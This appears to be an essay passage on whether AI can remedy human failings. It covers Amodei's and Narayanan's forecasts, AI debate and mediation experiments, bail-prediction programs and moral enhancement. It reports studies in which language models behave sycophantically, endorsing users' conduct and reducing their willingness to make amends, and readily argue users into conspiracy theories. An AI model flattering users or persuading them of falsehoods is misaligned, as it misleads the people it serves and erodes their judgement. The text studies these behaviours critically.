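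People choose the weights used in ranking, so it is not really an outside force either. According to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, Zuckerberg resisted extending a change that would have reduced the spread of false and divisive posts if it meant losing much engagement on Facebook. Facebook replied that it had made other changes that somewhat hurt its own interests. If the documents are accurate, this was an ordinary case of someone favoring his own company.

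Legislators can limit that choice. Since 2023, EU law has required the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling each user. If Gauthier and colleagues are right about why switching off X's ranking did so little, this option will help new users more than people who already follow the accounts the software recommended.

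## Whether more intelligence is what society lacks

Facebook made its users better informed but no kinder. Facts are useful only to someone who can work out what to do with them, and people who put their hopes in AI think society is short of this ability. They believe disease, poverty and bad government persist mainly because nobody has been clever enough to end them, and that machines will soon supply as much intelligence as anyone can use.

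Intelligence can be what society lacks only if most social problems are unsolved puzzles and people act on the solutions. But even a problem with a known solution may have a cleverer one. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis since about 1950, yet it still kills more than a million people a year, partly because the standard treatment takes months and many patients live far from a clinic or stop taking the pills. A drug that worked in one dose would save many of them even if the clinics and the patients' habits stayed the same. It is therefore hard to say in advance how much intelligence could achieve.

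### Five limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He called it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asked what it could achieve in five to ten years.

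He expected its effect to fall somewhere between transforming the world within days and adding almost nothing. He borrowed the economists' idea of a marginal return, the amount that one more unit of something adds. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from another pilot, and extra intelligence likewise adds little when something else is in short supply. He listed five limits of this kind.

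| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so experiments on them take time |
| Need for data | Physicists cannot choose between theories without more measurements from particle accelerators |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, very far ahead |
| Constraints from humans | Regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight |
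| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light |

Amodei expects intelligent machines to look for ways around these limits, so that most loosen with time and only the laws of physics stay fixed. For example, biologists might learn to do experiments in a dish that now require live animals, or help governments design faster drug trials.

Amodei is most confident about biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress in the field. Many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another twenty-five years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This suggests that ideas were scarcer than money or equipment, and Amodei thinks enough talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as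 fast. However, missed opportunities are much easier to recognise afterwards, which weakens this evidence.

He also hopes that AI will help cure most mental illness and treat everyday troubles such as a quick temper. He suspects that better mental health would ease problems that seem political or economic. If so, technology would change people's dispositions, which critics of utopia say it cannot do. But these treatments would help people who want to change, and a ruler who enjoys power has no reason to seek one.

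Amodei is less sure about poverty, since economies depend more on what people will agree to do. Corruption makes countries poorer, which leads to more corruption. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in the developing world, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, $2,000 per person becomes about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten, so even in this scenario reaching China's level would take about ten years, and longer if the population grows.

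*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but argues that human imperfections and existing laws and institutions would hold progress back more than he expected. Both writers accept that people slow progress but disagree about how much.

### Peace and democracy

Amodei made a much larger concession about politics. Even if AI ended most disease and poverty, he wrote, "Humans are still a threat to each other." He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy and peace as he expected it to favour health. Unlike a virus, an enemy can use AI too. He also thought AI would probably improve propaganda and surveillance, which help autocrats in particular.

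His political answer was for a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in AI, use it for military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined. He admitted that this would take "extraordinarily wise decisions" about when to threaten and when to share. The plan therefore depends on the good judgement of a few leaders. It would give them power that nobody outside the coalition could check, which raises James Madison's concern about how to check leaders from inside.

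More generally, Amodei is hopeful because he thinks people's intuitions about fairness, cooperation and autonomy build on one another over time, while destructive impulses often do not. Someone who agrees that children should not die of preventable diseases, for example, can be led step by step to agree that this applies to everyone's children. The abolition of slavery fits this account, but the twentieth century's wars show that people can also lose such gains quickly. Amodei relies on human nature here, and he expects AI only to speed up a movement that people have already begun.

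### From promise to test

On 26 January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a darker essay of about 20,000 words. He still expects a far better world eventually and thinks the odds are good, but he doubts whether our political and social systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring. He worries that AI systems might act against people of their own accord, that murderers, rulers and companies might misuse them, and that people might lose their work. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

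He argues that few people want to kill on a huge scale and that those who do mostly lack the skill, while the people with the skill usually have careers and a lot to lose. Suppose 10,000 people in the world would release a deadly germ if they could, but only one in 100,000 of them has the skill. The chance that at least one of them could do it is about 10%. If an AI adviser raised the share to one in a hundred, about a hundred of them could do it, although nobody had become more malicious.

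Amodei takes seriously the objection that such people may lack the patience for a project lasting months, or may fear infecting themselves. But he calls this flimsy protection, because it would fail if even one person were an exception.

He argues that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and some people refuse. This recalls Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which few volunteers obeyed to the end once others had refused. An army of drones would include nobody who might refuse. He also thinks democracy depends on the economy's need for ordinary people's work, so it could weaken if machines did that work. Sun Liping made a similar argument based on the oil states.

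Amodei also counts AI companies among the dangers, which he admits is awkward for the head of one. The money at stake makes AI "such a glittering prize" that he doubts civilisation can restrain it. Anthropic's filters against requests for help with biological weapons add close to 5% to the cost of running some of its models, and a rival could save that money by leaving the filters out. He also cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He supports requiring such companies to screen orders, but American federal law does not require it. In both cases people already know what to do, so more intelligence would add little.

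In the first essay, human failings mostly delay the benefits of AI. In the second, they also influence what people use it for, which is close to Toyama's thesis that technology magnifies what people already intend. Most of the remedies are rules and checks: laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, limits on selling chips to China, taxes on large fortunes, and close public scrutiny of AI companies.

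He rules out one obvious remedy, a general halt or major slowdown, because he thinks other companies or authoritarian countries would continue anyway. He may be right, but he is not a neutral judge, since Anthropic makes its money by continuing. If he is right, the obstacle is mostly distrust, which can keep people from slowing down even when they would all prefer to.

### AI as normal technology

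Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out a very different view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet and predicted that its large effects on the economy and society would take decades. They explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

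They separate stages that forecasts often combine. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns these into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the slower process by which organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of it. Benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI can do, measure only the first stage.

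In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave reasons to expect a speed limit at each stage. Product developers have to turn something that usually works into something people can rely on, which is why self-driving cars took decades. Users need time to learn, and diffusion requires new business models, laws and norms.

His historical example is the electric factory. American cities had power stations from the 1880s, but many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. Productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s, after owners had put a small motor in each machine and rearranged their buildings around the flow of work. The change was slow because owners had already paid for the old buildings and nobody yet knew the best layout for the new ones, not because the owners were especially foolish or lazy.

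Amodei accepts that adoption takes time but thinks this will "merely buy us time". He expects new companies to help old ones adopt AI or, failing that, to replace them. A firm that starts with AI has no old layout to replace. This is a reasonable reply for software or accounting, where a start-up can win customers quickly. It works less well for courts, schools and hospitals, because nobody can easily set up a rival court.

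The two sides also differ over AI that builds better AI, known as recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) argued that the normal-technology framework holds unless there is a discontinuity of this kind. Even then, he said, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Amodei thinks that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models, and that it may build its successors without human help by 2027 or 2028. If he is right, Narayanan's exception matters a great deal, but the change would still affect invention first and would not immediately speed up institutions such as courts.

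### People who push back

Forecasters on both sides often treat society as either a strong or a weak brake. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026) thinks that this leaves out most of what people do when a new technology threatens them. He criticises two pessimistic scenarios, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many small harms add up to collapse, and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues in which AI gradually pushes people out of the economy, culture and government. In both, he says, problems make each other worse and hardly anybody resists. He thinks real people would join unions, vote for new parties, pass laws or sabotage the machines, and any of these could change the course of events.

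Jedlička also stresses that people act on what they believe is coming. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail by leading customers to withdraw their money. He proposes the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect extremely powerful AI, whether or not it ever arrives. Young people might avoid whole professions, for example, or one country might attack another's data centres before they were finished.

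Optimistic forecasts have much the same gap. In 2024 Amodei worried that some people would refuse the benefits of AI, but he expected most of them to change their minds, since movements against technology have mostly been "more bark than bite". He noted that individuals rarely hold back a consumer product for long, but that voters and governments can stop something like nuclear power. Germany closed its last working reactors in 2023. By 2026 he was describing a growing backlash against AI, including demands to ban new data centres, and complaining that it was aimed at the wrong targets.

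The weakness of Jedlička's approach is that his mechanisms could push events in almost any direction. Protest might delay AI, improve it or drive it into the hands of less careful governments. He presents his paper as a way to widen the range of futures that forecasters consider, and it does that, but he doesn't say which is likely.

### Proofs and software

Mathematics and software differ in how many of these limits apply to them. Amodei wrote that by January 2026, AI models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems.

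Most of his five limits hardly apply to a proof. It needs no laboratory, patients or new data, and nobody has to change a law or a habit before it counts. Someone still has to check it, but checking a proof is usually much quicker than finding one. If intelligence is the main thing lacking in any field, that field is probably mathematics, so his argument implies that progress will be fastest there.

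Software is a useful comparison because computers can check much of it too, but people have to decide what to build and other people have to want it. Amodei reported in the same essay that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. But even when coding becomes much faster, the amount of finished software can increase only slightly.

Suppose a team writes 10 changes to its software each week, and its reviewers have time to check 13. The team releases all 10. With AI it writes 28, which is 180% more, but the reviewers can still check only 13. Releases rise by 30%, and 15 unchecked changes join the queue every week. A better coding tool would lengthen the queue without increasing releases.

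The team could also use AI to review the changes. If it could then release all 28, the next limit would be the users, who have only so much time and already own most of the apps they want. The numbers in this example are invented. Real gains are hard to measure, partly because people can badly misjudge how much time a tool saves them. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but that does not make people better judges of their own speed.

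Laboratories can develop the same kind of queue. Amodei points out that experiments on animals can take months and those on people often take years. If AI helped scientists think of hypotheses faster than they could test them, the backlog of untested ideas would grow.

A long backlog of untested hypotheses can also be useful. A laboratory that can test ten hypotheses a year is better off choosing from a hundred than from twelve, provided someone can tell which are promising.

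We would expect this pattern from both Narayanan and Kapoor's stages and Amodei's list of limits, with fast progress where only intelligence is scarce and slower progress where people or experiments have to keep up. We can't tell from either how long the limits other than intelligence will last. AI coding tools have been in wide use for only a few years, and factory owners needed decades to rearrange their buildings.

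### Failings and ordinary delays

A critic of utopia might take these bottlenecks as proof that people are the problem. One way to check is to ask whether the delay would remain if everyone involved were honest, careful and fair-minded.

| Delay | Would it remain among such people? |
|---|---|
| Doctors wait five years to learn whether a cancer drug prevents relapses | Yes |
| Reviewers can check only 13 of 28 changes | Yes, until the firm hires more of them or automates the work |
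| A factory owner has to rebuild around electric motors | Yes, though perhaps for less time |
| A town cannot agree whether to flood a valley for a reservoir | Often, because good people can want different things |
| Parents refuse a vaccine because of a false rumour | Mostly not |
| An official holds up a permit until he gets a bribe | No |

The bottlenecks in software and science seem to exist mainly because checking and testing take time, which counts against the strong form of the fallibility thesis. Partiality may also play a small part, for instance if managers reward programmers for the amount of code they write.

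It helps the utopians less than they might hope. Money, equipment and better tools can gradually reduce ordinary delays, so the gains from AI in medicine and software will probably keep growing. The delays in the last two rows have a different cause. AI might make it easier to expose a corrupt official, but someone with authority would still have to want to punish him.

Some constraints that look like obstacles are useful. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an American drug regulator, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. The manufacturer's American partner complained about the delay. In countries that had allowed the drug, it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. Amodei thinks clinical trials involve a lot of unnecessary bureaucracy, and many researchers agree. But in 1960 the only way to find out that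 this delay was necessary was to wait for the evidence.

### What AI executives write

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, studied how the people who build and fund AI describe it. He defines "techno-supremacy" as excessive trust that technology is the best way to solve complex social problems. He listed nineteen people with power over AI, mostly heads of large companies and investment firms, and collected essays, articles and book chapters they had published since 2017. He kept fourteen texts, two each by Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja. Elon Musk was among the nineteen but had published nothing that qualified.

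Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences as supporting or opposing the doctrine, gave some labels double weight and adjusted for the length of the text. A text's score is its supporting points minus its opposing points. For example, if a 2,000-word essay has six sentences that present technology as the engine of progress, that is three per thousand words, which is doubled to six points.

The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the range was wide. Andreessen's two texts, including his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, were extreme and one-sided. Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy leaned strongly the other way. Pérez-Urbina classed *Machines of Loving Grace* as "benign techno-optimism", meaning that it combines high hopes with serious counterarguments and non-technological remedies. The executives generally became more enthusiastic after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022,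 and their views grew further apart.

Ten of the fourteen texts combined the promise of a much better future with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. In one of them, Altman wrote that in the future "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now". The executives often acknowledged risks, but commonly as a step towards proposing more technology. Decades earlier, Rob Kling had noticed the same habit in writing about computers.

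The scoring tends to overstate how strongly an author holds the doctrine. The "utopian future" label covers any belief that technology can create a "better, even utopian world", so it includes ordinary optimists as well as utopians. An author who refutes a worry about AI gains points for the doctrine even if the refutation is correct. The sample is also small, with fourteen texts by seven men. But the differences between Andreessen and Amodei are large enough to remain even if many of the labels are disputed.

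Claims like these can help the people who make them. Promising enormous benefits attracts investors and staff and makes delay look harmful, while claiming that AI is inevitable makes public objections look pointless. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses today's technology "prophets" of also claiming that only they can keep humanity safe from what they are building.

Such claims can also help make themselves true, as with Jedlička's bank. Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling became a target that chip companies planned around. If investors believe powerful AI is inevitable, they will pay for the data centres it needs.

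Amodei saw part of this danger. In 2024 he explained that he had avoided writing about the benefits of AI partly because companies that do so can sound like propagandists. He also disliked leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. Two years later, however, he wrote that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor.

A claim can benefit the person who makes it and still be true. Vaccine makers profit when people believe that vaccines work, and vaccines do work. A more useful test is whether the speaker says what could go wrong and what would prove him mistaken. Amodei discusses both at length, while Andreessen barely mentions them.

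### Humility and hope

Some writers have tried to keep the ambition of utopian thinking without its certainty. Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to very advanced AI, has proposed aiming for "viatopia", a good intermediate state, instead of an ideal end point. One version is a "long reflection", in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and takes its time debating what a good life is.

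In September 2026, Stephen Cave, who directs the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, made a related proposal in *Principles for a New Utopianism* (Cave, 2026). He argues that people need visions of a better society as well as ways to avoid disaster. Drawing on the turmoil of the twentieth century, he calls for a pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope. He wants people to decide which changes they want from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and to use it to create conditions in which people can flourish.

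Cave treats the future as a choice, whereas writers in the tradition Howard Segal described supplied a blueprint and usually expected technology to bring it about. Cave's emphasis on humility resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's argument, made during the Second World War, that reformers should remove the worst evils one at a time. Popper thought that anyone who tried to rebuild a whole society to a plan would need to silence critics, and would then never learn which parts of the plan had failed.

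The difficulty is who gets to choose. The DeepMind Institute, which published the essay, is part of Google DeepMind, one of the companies racing to build this kind of AI. Most people have no say in what the company builds. People would also disagree about which changes they want, as the town did about its reservoir. Humility is useful here because a town that is unsure of its decision can prefer plans it could later undo. It could remove a pipeline fairly easily, but it could not restore the families' valley.

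## Whether AI would correct human failings or reproduce them

A town that can't agree about its reservoir could ask an AI to help with the disagreement. Earlier machines could survey the valley or pump the water, but an AI can also respond to a resident's mistaken belief about the dam, draft a compromise or tell the council what to decide. Some philosophers would go further and use drugs or genetics to make people less selfish. If any of this works, technology could reduce human failings directly instead of working around them. But people build AI systems, train them on human writing and decide what they are for, so the systems could also pick up the failings they are supposed to correct.

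### Arguing with believers

In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported an experiment in which about 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. Each participant then debated the theory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later. About a quarter ended up thinking the theory more likely false than true. Many researchers had assumed that facts would do little to change such beliefs, because people hold them to feel safe or to show loyalty to a group.

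In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied why talking with an AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories. They changed one feature of the conversation at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. They told some participants that the AI would try to change their minds. For others they called the exchange a debate, halved the length of the replies or replaced the conversation with a single message. The effect persisted in every case. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. They suggest that a person with the same evidence might do about as well, although nobody could know enough about every theory a stranger might bring up.

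These results are evidence against the view that people believe false things mainly because they want to. Many of the participants seem never to have heard a good answer to their specific reasons for believing. However, they had volunteered for a paid study, and a committed believer at home can close the chat window.

Conversation with an AI can strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory as well as weaken it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. When the AI argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale. When it argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points. The ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards, promoted the theories about as readily and effectively. People also rated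 the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it.

Even here, the AI was slightly better at arguing against a conspiracy theory than for it. It shifted the beliefs of 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, but only 7% when it argued for it. The gap grew when the researchers told the ordinary model to use only accurate claims. The model then raised belief by only 4.6 points but could still lower it by 11. A follow-up conversation that corrected the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start, and a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. These safeguards are effective and easy to apply, but someone trying to spread a conspiracy theory would not use them.

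### An AI mediator

Many disagreements do not come from false beliefs. To mediate these, researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who thought that people who argue freely and rationally can reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes how it works.

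About five people each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements that the group might accept. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the program holds a simulated election with those rankings. The participants vote on the leading statements. They then write criticisms of the winner, and the program repeats the process with the criticisms included.

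Participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time, although the mediators were trained and could earn a bonus. The groups were also less divided afterwards, whereas groups whose members only read one another's opinions were not. The margin is modest, and the machine's statements benefited slightly from being somewhat longer. But the machine wrote them in seconds, and human deliberation can take years. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a public consultation on how to allocate donated kidneys in the United States, which produced a fairer system that doctors and patients praised but took twenty years.

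An engineer has to choose a rule for what counts as fair before the residents write anything. Suppose five residents consider two statements about the reservoir, and the program predicts how much each would agree, out of 10. Four would give "build it" a 9, and the farmer in the valley would give it a 1. All five would give "build a smaller one and compensate the farmer" a 6. Adding up the scores favours the first statement by 37 to 30. Judging each statement by its least satisfied resident favours the second by 6 to 1. Tessler and colleagues see a visible rule as an advantage, because it is easier to challenge than a human mediator's instinct. They also report that the machine at first weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their size, but gave minorities extra weight after the round of criticism.

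*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's objection that a system designed to maximise agreement may undermine people's freedom to argue things out for themselves. On Volpe's reading, Habermas did not think debate should be organised to produce consensus. The objection matters most when people have a lot to lose. The participants were mostly strangers discussing national policy for an hour, and none of them risked losing a farm. A farmer could endorse a pleasant statement about "balancing water security with rural life" without agreeing to move.

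### Advice that agrees with the user

People also consult AI about their quarrels, often giving it only their own side. Researchers call an AI sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

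Part of the test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer in all of them, but the models sided with the writer in 51%. The voters may have been wrong in some cases, but probably not in half.

The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI or a more critical one. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In related experiments with imagined conflicts, these effects did not depend on whether the replies were warm or machine-like, or whether participants thought a person had written them. People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were keener to use it again. In a preprint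 of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the sycophantic replies were much less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, and suggest this as a reason participants were less willing to make amends.

The experiment measured intentions right after a conversation, so it does not show how many apologies people failed to make. It also compared two kinds of AI with each other, not with having no conversation, so the difference might come partly from the critical AI making people humbler. That would mean an AI can reduce partiality if its makers want it to. But people would have to choose the critical AI, and in these experiments they preferred the other. Myra Cheng told Stanford (2026) that AI advice does not by default tell people they are wrong, and that she worries they will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations.

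### Persuasion for any cause

Besides flattering people, which leaves their opinions unchanged, an AI can shift those opinions in whatever direction its operator chooses. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 text conversations, most of them about British policy. They measured how far opinions moved towards the persuader's side on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group who had chatted about something unrelated.

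| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The AI's advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. These limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

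The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false, and felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This fits both sets of experiments on conspiracy theories, because people respond to evidence but have little time to check it. So whether AI persuasion makes people wiser depends mainly on whether the people who write its instructions are honest.

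The effects may also fade with time. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had vanished. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. These results suggest that a single conversation does little lasting harm or good, though a chatbot that someone uses every day might do more.

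Hackenburg and colleagues worry that persuasive AI will favour those who can afford the best systems, or the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. They also point out that cheap, skilful persuasion could help a small charity compete with a rich one. Under Toyama's amplification thesis, we would expect the rich to gain more, but if everyone has access to the same chatbot, the smaller group may gain more because it previously lacked a skilled advocate.

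### Judges and a prediction program

When an AI only advises, a person still makes the decision. In some cases a program could decide instead, and the best-known evidence concerns bail. After an arrest in New York, a judge decided whether the defendant would wait for trial at home or in jail. State law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues trained a program on several hundred thousand New York cases from 2008 to 2013. The program used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. They estimated that it could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates.

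Comparing the program with judges is difficult because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. The researchers relied on the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that the courts assigned cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The records show which of the lenient judge's 90 returned. The program picks the ten riskiest of those 90 to jail, leaving 80 free. Because both judges saw similar defendants, the program chose better than the strict judge if more of its 80 returned than of his.

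Judges made serious mistakes. They released almost half of the defendants whom the program put in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to return to court. A program that merely imitated the judges' usual decisions also did better than they did, probably because it left out their moods and irrelevant impressions. Drivers make similar errors of judgement, and a computer seems well suited to reducing them.

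The main objection is that the records may contain other people's prejudice. A court knows who missed a hearing, but many states also want to predict crime, and they can only count arrests, which depend on where the police patrol. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a risk score that Florida courts used. Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk label. The maker of COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups.

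AI can both correct human failings and reproduce them. Suppose a program predicts who will be rearrested in two groups of 100 people, and police will rearrest 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second. The program labels 50 people in the first group "high risk" and is right about 30 of them. It labels 20 in the second and is right about 12. The label is therefore right 60% of the time in both groups. But the program wrongly labels 20 of the 50 people in the first group who will not be rearrested, or 40%, and only 8 of the 80 in the second, or 10%. Kleinberg and two colleagues proved in 2016 that no imperfect score can be fair in all the usual senses when the groups' rates differ. Human judges face the same conflict, though they rarely have to state how they resolve it.

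Accountability is another problem. A Wisconsin court used a COMPAS score in sentencing Eric Loomis, who complained that he could not examine how the program worked because the company kept it secret. The state's supreme court upheld his sentence in 2016 but required warnings about the score's limits. A government can easily end such secrecy by requiring a published method, but it is harder to decide whom to blame when a court relies on that method and jails someone who would have returned to court.

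Judges may also ignore a program. The law professor Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky, which in 2011 began requiring judges to consider a risk score. Judges released slightly more people at first, then gradually returned to their old habits. The gains that Kleinberg and colleagues calculated would require judges to follow the program or be replaced by it.

Someone still has to set the goal. A program can predict missed court dates, but it cannot work out how many missed dates would justify keeping a possibly innocent person in jail for a month. In 2019 New York's legislature settled part of that question by ending cash bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. This change, which did not involve AI, did more to keep many defendants out of jail than a better prediction would have.

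### Making people better

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu agree with critics of utopia about much of human nature, but conclude that we should change it. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human morality evolved in small groups. We care most about people near us and the next few days, we feel more responsible for harm we do than for harm we allow, and a thousand deaths hardly move us more than ten. These tendencies mattered less when one person could kill only a few others. Now a small group might kill millions with a germ, and whole populations can damage the climate without anyone feeling guilty.

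They add that harming is generally easier than helping, since anyone with a car can kill several people in a moment but few of us get the chance to save as many. Greater knowledge therefore increases the danger unless people also become morally better. They think moral education works too slowly and want scientists to look for biomedical ways to improve people morally, which they call moral enhancement. This view is nearly the opposite of the hope that intelligence is what society lacks.

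There is little evidence that such methods exist. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues found that a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin made people trust strangers more in an investment game, but a much larger replication in 2020 found no overall effect. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that oxytocin made people favour their own group, which is the failing that Persson and Savulescu most want to reduce. Molly Crockett and colleagues found that an antidepressant that raises the effect of serotonin made volunteers less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, and more willing to accept unfair offers. Whether these changes are improvements depends on one's view of morality.

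The philosopher John Harris objects that moral enhancement would take away the "freedom to fall". If people could not choose to do wrong, he thinks, there would be no virtue in doing right. Persson and Savulescu reply that kind people are no less free than cruel ones, and that people who took a drug to strengthen their sympathy would still decide for themselves. This seems right for a mild drug. In a thought experiment, they also defend a much stronger intervention, a "God Machine", which is a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and steps in only when someone is about to choose a terrible crime such as murder. It would take some freedom from would-be murderers to save their victims' lives.

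The more practical objection concerns who would be in charge. The people who most need moral enhancement are the least likely to volunteer for it. Forcing it on them would take a government with enormous power over its citizens' minds, and its officials would start out as fallible as everyone else. Reinhold Niebuhr thought even the best people remain partly selfish, so he would have expected these officials to exempt themselves. Countries would also hesitate to make their citizens gentler unless their rivals did the same.

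### The Pope on human limits

Leo XIV (2026) objects to the ambition itself in *Magnifica Humanitas*, a papal encyclical dated 15 May on protecting the human person in the age of AI. In its third chapter, *Technology and Dominance*, he contrasts two building projects from the Bible. The builders of the Tower of Babel worked together on a plan that "dominates and ultimately dehumanizes", while the people of Jerusalem shared responsibility for rebuilding their ruined city piece by piece under Nehemiah.

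The Pope is not against building, since both examples are construction sites, and he calls AI a valuable tool that needs vigilance. He criticises transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of human biology with technology, and posthumanism, which expects or welcomes something beyond the human. Both, in his view, are stories behind much of the enthusiasm for AI. He argues that human limits are part of what makes people great and that the genuine "more than human" is found in God's grace. The chapter ends with Saint Augustine's "two cities and two loves", the teaching that love of self builds one kind of society and love of God another.

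This is a religious version of the claim that a society's character depends more on what its members love than on what they can do. Readers who do not believe in grace can still accept part of the argument. Someone who never needed help would have fewer reasons to be patient or grateful, and people who cannot bear their own limits may despise other people's.

A transhumanist could answer that medicine has been removing limits for centuries, and that few people would want smallpox or short sight back. The Catholic Church runs thousands of hospitals, so it does not defend every limit. It is harder to say which limits are worth keeping. Persson and Savulescu could add that they want to make people less likely to destroy one another, not superhuman. The Pope's contrast between Babel and Jerusalem still applies to their proposal, because it concerns who makes the plan. A cure that patients ask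 for looks more like Nehemiah's wall than one that a government gives to everyone in secret.

### How the failings get in

An AI meant to improve people has to be built from human material, and language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including its prejudices. In 2024 Tiancheng Hu, Yara Kyrychenko and colleagues asked dozens of models to complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are". Sentences about "we" were roughly twice as likely to be positive, and sentences about "they" roughly twice as likely to be negative. This resembles the partiality that Henri Tajfel found among people assigned to meaningless groups. The researchers could strengthen the bias by training a model on partisan posts. They could weaken it by removing positive "we" sentences and negative "they" sentences from the training text, which is much easier than changing a person's upbringing.

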